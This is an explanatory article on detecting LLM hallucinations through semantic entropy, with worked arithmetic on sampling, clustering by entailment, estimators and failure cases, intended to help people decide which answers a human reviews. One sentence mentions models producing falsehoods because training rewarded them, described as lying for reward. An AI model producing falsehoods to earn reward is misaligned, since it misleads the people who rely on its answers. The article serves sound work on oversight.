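# Semantic entropy and sampling consistency as hallucination flags for human review

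## What a hallucination flag is and why disagreement might signal error

A hallucination flag is an automatic warning that a language model's answer is likely to be wrong, so that a person reviews it before anyone relies on it. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, and a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. One kind of check puts the same question to the same model several times and measures how much the answers disagree in meaning.

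A reviewer who spends five minutes on each answer can check about a hundred in a working day, but a busy system can produce that many in a few minutes. A flag helps choose which answers to review. Choosing at random wastes most of the reviewer's time if most answers are right, and tone is a poor guide because models usually write false answers as fluently as true ones. The score behind the flag can also be used to withhold an answer, warn the user, or trigger a search for better sources, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the *Nature* paper that made this approach widely known.

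Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles. In 35% of them it meant a confident factual error, in 40% any factual error, in 21% a departure from a source document, and in 4% an inconsistency within one response. Two detectors with the same reported score may therefore be detecting different problems.

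### How a model samples an answer

A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each token affects the probabilities of all later tokens, so two runs that diverge at a single token can make different claims.

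Temperature controls how random each draw is. The software raises every token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1 these stay the same, at 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and at 0.1 they become 0.98 and 0.02. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, so at 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45.

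Temperature affects a flag because it changes how much the sampled answers disagree. Near 0, nearly all of them agree, even when the model has two almost equal candidates, and at very high temperatures they vary even on well-known facts. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1 to measure disagreement, and one more at 0.1 to estimate the model's best answer, which they grade as right or wrong. They report that the details of the sampling scheme made little difference. But in *Semantic Uncertainty*, an earlier paper from the same Oxford group, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that temperature and sampling method could affect performance significantly, so it would be unwise to use a setting on a new model without testing it.

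Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers, but the remaining variation is accidental and a poor substitute for deliberate sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, adding them in a different order can slightly change the sum, which can affect which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

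Users of some current models cannot set the temperature. Two of Anthropic's models ignore the setting, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that allows only the default value of 1. However, a user-compiled table in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows GPT-5.2 accepting a temperature when its reasoning mode is off. Operators can still ask the restricted models the same question repeatedly, but only with the randomness the provider chose.

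### Confabulations and errors with other causes

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the drug's target, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, a different mutant. The instructions are identical each time, and only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, differs. The researchers call such a wrong answer a confabulation because it is both false and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the seed determines whether it appears.

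Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors that look the same to a reader but have different causes. A model may consistently give the same wrong answer because it learned a common misconception from its training text. It may produce falsehoods because its training rewarded them, which they describe as lying in pursuit of a reward. Its reasoning may also fail systematically or carry over badly to a new kind of question. They claim only to detect confabulations, and they write that their method "does not guarantee factuality" because it does not help when outputs are systematically bad.

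The division between types of error is based on mechanism, but the test for it uses only the model's behaviour. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the Oxford group's blog post explaining the paper, describes the test as asking again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes. The test appeals for human review because no one has to know the right answer to run it, and the questions worth automating are often ones the reviewer could not answer offhand.

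### From disagreement to missing knowledge

If a model has learned a fact, it puts most of its probability on one answer, and repeated samples return that answer. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over many plausible answers, so the samples differ. The flag therefore treats disagreement between samples as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, which makes its answer more likely to be wrong.

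In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July (written "03-07", in the requested day-month order), 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on hallucinations about such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

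The model must also guess rather than decline, so a disagreement score has fewer guesses to catch when a model declines more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing, since a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" earns none. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the time and was wrong on 75% of questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong on 26%.

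Agreement between samples does not prove that an answer is true, because a model that has absorbed a misconception will repeat it in every sample. A model that lacks a fact can also favour one guess, perhaps 1 January when asked for a date. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Nature* paper, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Sebastian Farquhar warned that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic".

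Disagreement does not prove error. In the sotorasib case, the answer shown to the reviewer may well be the correct one, G12C, and still be flagged, because the score describes how the model behaves on the question, not the particular answer it gave. Some questions have several right answers, so a model asked to name a river in France could name a different one each time without making a mistake. Answers can also differ only in detail. Farquhar and colleagues report an example in which the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different meanings, so the method predicted a confabulation even though the model's answer was compatible with the reference answer.

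Researchers also disagree about what the spread reveals. Farquhar and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge. Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares an author, Yarin Gal, with the *Nature* paper, interpret varying errors in almost the opposite way. They take a question that a model got wrong and ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they conclude that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". They reserve "confabulation" for a question the model gets wrong under every variant without ever expressing doubt. Both groups would therefore use "confabulation" for a model that gives various dates for a birthday and never the right one. But sotorasib, the *Nature* paper's model case of confabulation, would be a semantic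 illusion for Kim and colleagues.

Their figures suggest that the second type is common. Among the questions that two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered wrongly, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations in the new sense when the prompt did not invite the model to express uncertainty. But one right answer under any variant is enough to count as a semantic illusion, and a model guessing between G12C and G12D would soon produce one. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings gave no hints about the answer, but this does not rule out lucky guesses, so the test probably overstates how much the models have learned. A flag can work whether the model has partly learned the answer or is guessing, since varying answers accompany error in both cases. However, rephrasing the question may only help if the model has partly learned the answer. A fact it never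 learned has to come from an outside source.

### Entropy and the measures of a good flag

To turn disagreement into a score, researchers use entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For each possible answer, multiply its probability p by the natural logarithm of p; add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model answers G12C in five of ten samples and G12D in the other five. Each answer has an estimated probability of 0.5, so the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69, the maximum for two answers. The entropy falls to 0.33 if nine samples give one answer and one gives the other, and to zero if all ten agree.

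The usefulness of such a score depends on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. In a hypothetical test of ten questions, software samples ten answers to each question and never gets more than two different answers to the same question. A grader then marks the model's main answer to each question.

| Split of the ten sampled answers | Entropy | Questions answered right | Questions answered wrong |
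|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. The two wrong answers with the highest entropy rank above all six right ones, which adds 12, and the wrong answer at 0.50 ranks above five, which adds 5. The wrong answer at zero ties with four right ones, which adds 2, and ranks below the other two. The total is 19 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.79. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

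Rejection accuracy is the accuracy on the answers that remain after the system withholds the most uncertain ones. The model in the table is right on 60% of the questions. If the system withholds the two answers with the highest entropy, both wrong, six of the remaining eight are right, or 75%. Withholding four leaves five right out of six, or 83%. Entropy can't reliably raise accuracy further, because the last wrong answer has an entropy of zero, and so do four of the right ones.

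AUROC involves no threshold, but a working flag needs one, and the threshold affects the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that the system flags. If the system flags everything above 0.40, the reviewer receives three wrong answers and one correct one. That is one of the six correct answers, so the false-positive rate is 17%. The share of flagged answers that are correct is a different quantity, here one in four. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 flags one more correct answer and no more wrong ones, which doubles the false-positive rate to 33%.

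All this assumes that someone can tell when two answers mean the same thing, which is the hard part with free text. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which is entropy computed over meanings instead of wordings. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers and 0.33 if the first two are merged. They tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models, with short question-answering tasks. The *Nature* paper of June 2024 extended it to newer models, sentence-length answers and whole paragraphs, and added a version that needs no access to token probabilities. OATML also discloses that the group had fixed software bugs that made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been, so comparing the two papers' scores would exaggerate the progress between them.

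## Computing semantic entropy from sampled answers

To compute semantic entropy, software samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, estimates the probability of each group, and calculates the entropy of those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues estimate the probabilities either from the token probabilities of each answer or, in discrete semantic entropy, only by counting the answers in each group.

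### Sampling the answers

The *Nature* experiments prompt the model for a single brief but complete sentence and sample ten answers at temperature 1. Two more settings limit which tokens the model can choose at each step. Top-K sampling, with K set to 50, keeps only the 50 most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, set to 0.9, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the nucleus contains the first three, whose probabilities are rescaled to 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11.

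These limits keep very unlikely tokens from ruining an answer, but they can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a right and a wrong answer differ at one token, and the model assigns one option a probability of 0.92 and the other 0.08. The nucleus contains only the more likely token, so all ten answers agree and the entropy is zero. Even without the nucleus limit, 43% of ten-answer samples would not include the less likely answer.

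The entropy calculation excludes the separate answer generated at temperature 0.1, which the grader marks right or wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) and *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) use the same two temperatures and also take ten samples. The temperature for those samples is more a convention than an established optimum. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, because lower temperatures made the answers too uniform and higher ones made them less accurate.

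### Why entropy over wording misleads

Suppose ten sampled answers are all worded differently. Each wording has a share of 0.1, so the entropy over wordings is ln 10 = 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), the maximum for ten answers. But if all ten paraphrase one correct sentence, they form a single cluster when grouped by meaning. That cluster has a share of 1, and because ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. A flag based on wording would send the reviewer an answer that had the same meaning in every sample.

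Joshua Schrier (2024), in *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy*, asked GPT-4o ten times which university is closest to Arthur Avenue in the Bronx. Every answer was Fordham University, but the model used one sentence five times, another four times and a third once. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats, while the semantic entropy is 0.

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as meaning, so they can flag answers that the model gives consistently. Farquhar and colleagues compare semantic entropy with "naive entropy", which they compute from the probabilities of whole answers without grouping them by meaning. They asked Llama 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction covers refineries, power generation and mills. The model named the industrial sector every time but worded its answers differently, so naive entropy wrongly predicted a confabulation. When they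 asked about the function of the protein STARD10, each answer described a different function, and both measures were high.

The grouping step determines which differences between answers affect the entropy. Software puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. Any clustering mistakes carry over into the entropy calculation.

### Counting the answers

Discrete semantic entropy takes the share of sampled answers in a cluster as the probability of that meaning. If M answers fall into clusters of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, then

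DSE = −Σ (nᵢ/M) ln (nᵢ/M)

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, and the answers split 6, 3 and 1.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Another protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The discrete semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. The single stray answer accounts for a quarter of it, so one odd sample can noticeably raise the score.

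*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) correctly describes a cluster's probability as the fraction of answers in it, but the printed formula divides by the number of clusters instead of the number of answers. Code that follows the formula would produce "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33 in this example.

Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so the discrete score has at most 42 possible values. The lowest above zero is 0.33 nats, for a nine-to-one split, so every threshold between 0 and 0.33 flags the same questions. Different splits can also get the same score. One cluster of four and six single answers give 1.75 nats, and so do four pairs and two single answers, although only the first split has a single most common answer.

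Scores from different sources may also use different units, so a threshold copied from a paper is useless without its unit. Schrier used base-10 logarithms, following the worked example in the *Nature* supplement. When he asked GPT-4o who makes the best pizza on Arthur Avenue, the ten answers fell into nine clusters and scored 0.94. That equals 2.16 nats, which is close to the maximum and more than twice the 0.94 nats for the Fordham wordings. Some researchers instead rescale the score to run from 0 to 1. *HARDEN* (2026), a paper on generating harder test questions, divides the entropy by ln 3 for tasks with three possible labels and by ln 10 for ten sampled numerical answers. A threshold of 0.5 on that ten-answer scale corresponds to 1.15 nats.

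### Weighting answers by their probability

The other estimator starts from the probability of each answer. For a question x, a model gives an answer s a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

P(s | x) = Π P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

The probability of a meaning c is the sum over all the answers that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

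P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over every answer s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), over every meaning c

The software cannot list every possible answer, so it adds up the probabilities of the answers it has sampled. It first adjusts these probabilities for length, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, even though the model was equally confident in each token. The answers in the *Nature* experiments averaged 96 characters with a standard deviation of 70, so differences in length could easily have outweighed differences in confidence.

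Length normalisation replaces the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens with their mean:

P̄(s | x) = exp[(1/N) Σ ln P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)]

Here N is the number of tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both the short and the long answer.

These adjusted values are no longer probabilities of separate outcomes, so their total can exceed 1. Suppose three different ten-token answers have geometric means of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their true probabilities are 0.107, 0.028 and 0.006, which add up to 0.14, but their adjusted values add up to 2.1. If a cluster's total is above 1, its logarithm is positive, which could make the entropy negative, and a negative entropy makes no sense. The software therefore divides each cluster's total by the sum of all the cluster totals, so that the results add up to 1.

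If the adjusted probabilities in the earlier 6, 3 and 1 split add up to 0.42, 0.12 and 0.06 in the three clusters, the total is 0.60, and dividing each cluster's sum by that total gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three cluster sums are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and are lower than a real model would usually give.

| Meaning | Total before rescaling | Rescaled p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
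| KRAS G12C | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| KRAS G12D | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Another protein | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The entropy is 0.80 nats, compared with 0.90 from the counts, because the model gave the G12C answers more probability than their number suggests.

Length normalisation has a weak theoretical basis, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls it an ad hoc solution and describes an alternative, TokenSAR, which gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. Kuhn and colleagues found that normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, a set of questions with both long and short answers, and none on TriviaQA, where answers are usually a word or a short phrase.

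Length normalisation also flattens real differences in probability. In the example with three ten-token answers, the first is about 18 times as probable as the third, but normalisation reduces that ratio to 4 to 3. If the three answers have different meanings and each is counted once, the entropy rises from 0.67 to 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three meanings. The effect is stronger for longer answers, because normalisation takes the Nth root of the probability of an N-token answer.

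The 2023 paper used a different formula, which is still in use, so scores called semantic entropy can differ for the same answers. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln P(c | x) over the clusters, giving each cluster equal weight however often its meaning appeared. With the unscaled totals of 0.42, 0.12 and 0.06, this average is 1.93 instead of 0.80. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) calls the 2023 estimator improper and reports better results from taking the entropy of the estimated cluster probabilities, as the *Nature* formula does. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, part of a toolkit for measuring model uncertainty, offers both formulas and uses the 2023 one by default.

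### When the two estimators disagree

Farquhar and colleagues report that the discrete version performs about as well as the version that uses token probabilities. They used the discrete version for all their GPT-4 results because GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time. They write that the two estimates converge as the number of samples grows. This holds for ordinary sequence probabilities, but with length-normalised probabilities the two can converge to different values.

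With ten samples, the gap on a single question can be large. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) lists the probabilities of ten answers to the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" Five answers were Saudi Arabia, and the other five each named a different country. The table below shows the shares computed from these probabilities in three ways.

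| Answer | Times sampled | Probability of the answer | Share by count | Share if every sample adds its probability | Share if each answer counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 5 | 0.578 | 0.50 | 0.888 | 0.614 |
| Iraq | 1 | 0.121 | 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.128 |
| Kuwait | 1 | 0.089 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.095 |
| Iran | 1 | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.077 |
| Russia | 1 | 0.059 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.063 |
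| Qatar | 1 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| Entropy (nats) | | | 1.50 | 0.52 | 1.24 |

Counting overstates the spread here. The five rarer answers have a combined probability of 0.36, but by chance they made up half the samples. Vipulanandan and colleagues add the probability of Saudi Arabia five times, once for each sample, so the probabilities total 3.25 before rescaling. This understates the spread because a likely answer both appears more often and carries more weight each time. Using each answer's probability once gives an entropy of 1.24 nats, which is probably the best of the three estimates, since the six probabilities already add up to 0.94. LM-Polygraph has a setting that uses only unique responses, but it is off by default.

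Such gaps mostly cancel out over many questions. McCabe and colleagues tested five models with up to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions and found that the two estimators nearly agreed on average. This is unsurprising where software normalises for length, because if the geometric means are similar from one answer to the next, a cluster's total is roughly proportional to its number of answers. But the researchers also found that token probabilities help when a very rare meaning turns up too often in the sample, as several did in the oil question.

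Vipulanandan and colleagues argue that the sequence probabilities are uncertain because small perturbations of the model could shift them and change the entropy. They estimate this sensitivity with equations from quantum mechanics, without perturbing the language model, and then adjust the least stable probabilities. Their largest model has 13 billion parameters. The method needs token probabilities, so it cannot be used with a service that returns only text.

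Counting is a reasonable default for most reviewing systems. It works with any model and needs no length normalisation, and reviewers can check the result by hand. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes software that always computes the count-based score and adds probability-weighted versions only when a locally run model supplies the probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls the count-based measure cluster-assignment entropy.

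### Meanings that ten samples miss

Both estimators tend to underestimate entropy because a meaning that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the estimate. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this by assuming Zipf's law, under which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. If a model has five possible meanings under this assumption, ten samples will miss about one of them on average.

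Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from limited sightings. One of their methods, the Good–Turing estimate, assumes that if many species have been seen exactly once, there are probably more to find. In the 6, 3 and 1 split, one of ten answers has a meaning that appears only once, so the estimated coverage of the sample is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Chao and Shen's correction multiplies each share by this coverage and gives extra weight to meanings that a sample of this size could easily have missed. It raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

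McCabe and colleagues developed a variant that also uses the degree of similarity between answers to estimate the number of meanings. Because the true entropy is unknown, they measured error against the probability-weighted estimate from 100 samples. For Gemma 3 12B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 with plain counting to 0.69 with their variant. Their variant had the lowest error of the three count-based estimators they compared for every model and set of questions.

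This kind of correction assumes that the clusters are right. If the software wrongly separates two paraphrases, the extra cluster may already make the score too high. An answer left alone in its own cluster also looks like evidence of more unseen meanings, so the correction makes the error worse. In Schrier's pizza example, GPT-4o put "Many people say that Zero Otto Nove makes the best pizza" in a separate cluster from an answer saying that "Zero Otto Nove is widely acclaimed" for its pizza. The measured disagreement was partly a result of this grouping, and correcting the score upwards would exaggerate it further.

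### What the score leaves out

Semantic entropy scores the question rather than any one answer, so a 6, 3 and 1 split on sotorasib gives 0.90 whether the user sees G12C, G12D or the other protein. The low-temperature answer will usually have the most common meaning, but semantic entropy doesn't measure whether it does. Other measures depend on the answer shown. For example, semantic density, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes in its comparison, weighs the sampled answers by how close they are in meaning to the model's greedy answer, which is built by always taking the most likely token.

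The score measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning, not the probability of error. With ten samples it can reach 2.30, so a score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance that the answer is wrong. An even split between two answers scores 0.69 whether one of them is right or both are wrong. A cluster share of 0.6 means that the model gave that meaning in 60% of its samples, not that the meaning has a 60% chance of being correct. To find the error rate for a given score, an operator has to grade a set of answers from the same model on similar questions.

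McCabe and colleagues describe these scores as indicators of semantic diversity, and the same calculation is also used where diversity is not a fault. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) applies the *Nature* estimator, with length normalisation, to open-ended tasks.

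## Deciding which answers mean the same thing

A single wrong decision about whether two sampled answers agree can create a warning or remove one.

### The grouping algorithm

Farquhar and colleagues treat two answers as the same if each entails the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets KRAS", but the second does not entail the first because KRAS has other mutant forms, so the two count as different answers.

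The software takes the sampled answers one at a time:

1. It puts the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. It compares the next answer with the first member of an existing cluster, testing entailment in both directions.
3. If both tests succeed, the answer joins that cluster. If not, the software tries the first member of the next cluster.
4. If the answer matches no cluster, it starts a new one.

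Suppose a model gives four answers about sotorasib: "It targets KRAS G12C", "KRAS G12C", "It targets KRAS G12D" and "The G12C mutant of KRAS". The second answer joins the first in a cluster, the third starts a new cluster, and the fourth joins the first cluster without being compared with the second answer. The three-to-one split gives a discrete semantic entropy of 0.56 nats.

Comparing each answer with only one member of a cluster saves work. This shortcut is valid if sameness of meaning is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. That holds for meaning itself, but the software that judges the pairs does not always give transitive results.

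The entailment test must include the question, because a short answer may make no claim without it. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Without the question, the software would tend to separate short answers from full sentences that agree with them, and the score would rise whenever the model varied its style.

### Entailment models, prompted models and embeddings

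Farquhar and colleagues tried two kinds of model for comparing answers. The first, DeBERTa-large, is a fairly small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They attach the question to each answer and give DeBERTa the two combined texts. The second is a general-purpose model such as GPT-3.5. They give it the question and both answers in a prompt and ask whether the first answer semantically entails the second, allowing only the same three labels.

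The researchers chose GPT-3.5 to compare the meanings of sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters and led to good hallucination detection. DeBERTa did better on their training data for checking claims in biographies, where the regenerated answers are only a few words long.

A third method measures the distance between answers instead of testing for entailment. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the software calculates the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Answers whose cosine exceeds a chosen cut-off go into the same cluster. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on seven sets of questions, following the same procedure of comparing each answer with one representative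 per cluster.

Which answers count as the same then depends on the cut-off. Pawar and colleagues chose a separate one for each set of questions, from 0.80 for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, to 0.95 for a set of finance questions. Semantic entropy is appealing partly because it needs no data from the task at hand, and tuning the cut-off gives up that advantage. A cut-off is also specific to its embedding model, so a value of 0.80 from one system means little in another.

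Similarity above a cut-off is not transitive either. If two answers each have a cosine of 0.80 with the representative, their cosine with each other can be as low as 0.28 (2 × 0.80² − 1), far below the cut-off. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one answer is a vaguer version of another.

### False splits

A false split puts two compatible answers in different clusters and wrongly raises the score. This happened with the *Nature* paper's BSkyB question about a launch date. Of the three sampled answers the paper prints, one gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the strict test separates them. On their own, these answers would score 0.64 nats instead of zero. Naive entropy correctly predicted no confabulation for this question.

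The algorithm followed its definition. Farquhar and colleagues point out that separating a year from a full date would be right in some contexts, though probably not in this one. If the question had asked for the exact day, "1998" would have been inadequate. The right level of detail depends on what the user needs, and a general entailment test doesn't include that information.

For the biographies, the researchers loosened the test because DeBERTa was missing some real matches. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would merge the two BSkyB answers, but it makes the result depend on the order of the answers, because two precise answers that contradict each other can both join a cluster that starts with a vague one. For example, if "1998" comes before "1 October 1998" and "3 November 1998", both full dates are compatible with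 it, so all three share a cluster and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, the November date contradicts it and starts a second cluster, so the entropy is 0.64.

### False merges

A false merge puts answers that disagree in the same cluster. This is more dangerous for a reviewing system than a false split because it can keep a wrong answer out of the queue, while a false split wastes some of the reviewer's time.

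Embeddings are prone to matching answers that differ in meaning, because two sentences that differ in one digit are otherwise nearly identical. In one of the finance questions that Pawar and colleagues describe, the correct answer is 15 December 2022 and the model answers 15 December 2021. They also tested models on reading handwritten cheques, where one misread digit changes the amount but hardly affects the overall meaning of the text. In a third set of tasks, models summarise invented financial news full of similar company names and nearby figures. A summary can attribute a figure to the wrong bank and still match the correct summary in almost every word.

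An entailment judge should do better with such pairs, since it has a label for contradiction and "2021" contradicts "2022". But it can also miss a small difference, especially in a long answer. If a judge of either kind merged KRAS G12C with KRAS G12D, the score for a five-to-five split would fall from 0.69 nats to zero.

A score of zero can therefore mean that the model repeated itself or that the grouping missed a difference between its answers. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, the share of wrongly answered questions whose answers all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries. The 99% includes any errors whose differences the cut-off erased, as well as those the models repeated. A better judge can recover differences that exist in the samples, but it can't help when the model gave the same wrong answer ten times.

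An operator can check which has happened by reading the ten answers behind some of the zero scores. When the answer is a number, date or name, software could also extract it and check for exact matches.

Refusals cause another kind of false merge. If a model replies "unknown" every time, the replies agree, and the score would be zero even though the model has given no answer. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem with biographies written by GPT-4. When more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", they set the uncertainty to its maximum.

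### Questions with several right answers

Even perfect grouping would produce some false alarms, because an ambiguous question can have several acceptable answers with different meanings. One AmbigQA question asks about the size of a criminal jury, which varies by jurisdiction, so the reference answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15. If a model answers 12 six times, 6 twice and 15 twice, the software correctly separates the answers into three groups, and the discrete semantic entropy is 0.95 nats. That is slightly more than the 0.90 for a 6, 3 and 1 split on sotorasib, where four of the ten answers are wrong.

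Uncertainty can come from the question or the data (aleatoric) or from missing knowledge (epistemic). Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not try to separate the two, so their score rises for both. Naming the jurisdiction would fix the juror question. A flag may still be useful here, since a user could easily act on a number that applies in another country, but the reviewer should treat it as a sign that the question needs clarifying.

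### Scores without hard clusters

Clustering counts any two answers as having either the same meaning or different meanings. Semantic entropy therefore separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house", an example from *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The method in that paper takes into account how similar the answers are in meaning.

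It begins with the same entailment judgements. For each pair of answers, the software adds up two verdicts, one for each direction, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. These weights, which run from 0 to 2, form a matrix W with one row and one column per answer. A second matrix, D, has the row totals of W on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The heat kernel

K = exp(−tL), where L = D − W,

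spreads similarity through the network of answers, so that two answers count as more alike if they are both close to a third. The setting t controls how far it spreads. The software then rescales K so that its diagonal entries are equal and add up to 1, and computes

KLE = −Tr(K ln K) = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K. The eigenvalues show how the total similarity divides among independent directions, and since they also add up to 1, the formula can treat them like probabilities. If the answers are nearly identical, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the entropy is close to zero. If n answers have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the entropy is ln n. Physicists use the same quantity, the von Neumann entropy, for mixtures of quantum states.

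For two answers joined by an edge of weight w, the eigenvalues are 1/(1 + e^(−2tw)) and e^(−2tw)/(1 + e^(−2tw)). The table below uses t = 0.5, chosen for illustration.

| Verdicts on the pair | Weight w | Kernel Language Entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 2 | 0.37 | 0 |
| One entails the other, the reverse is neutral | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Neutral in both directions | 1 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
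| Each contradicts the other | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

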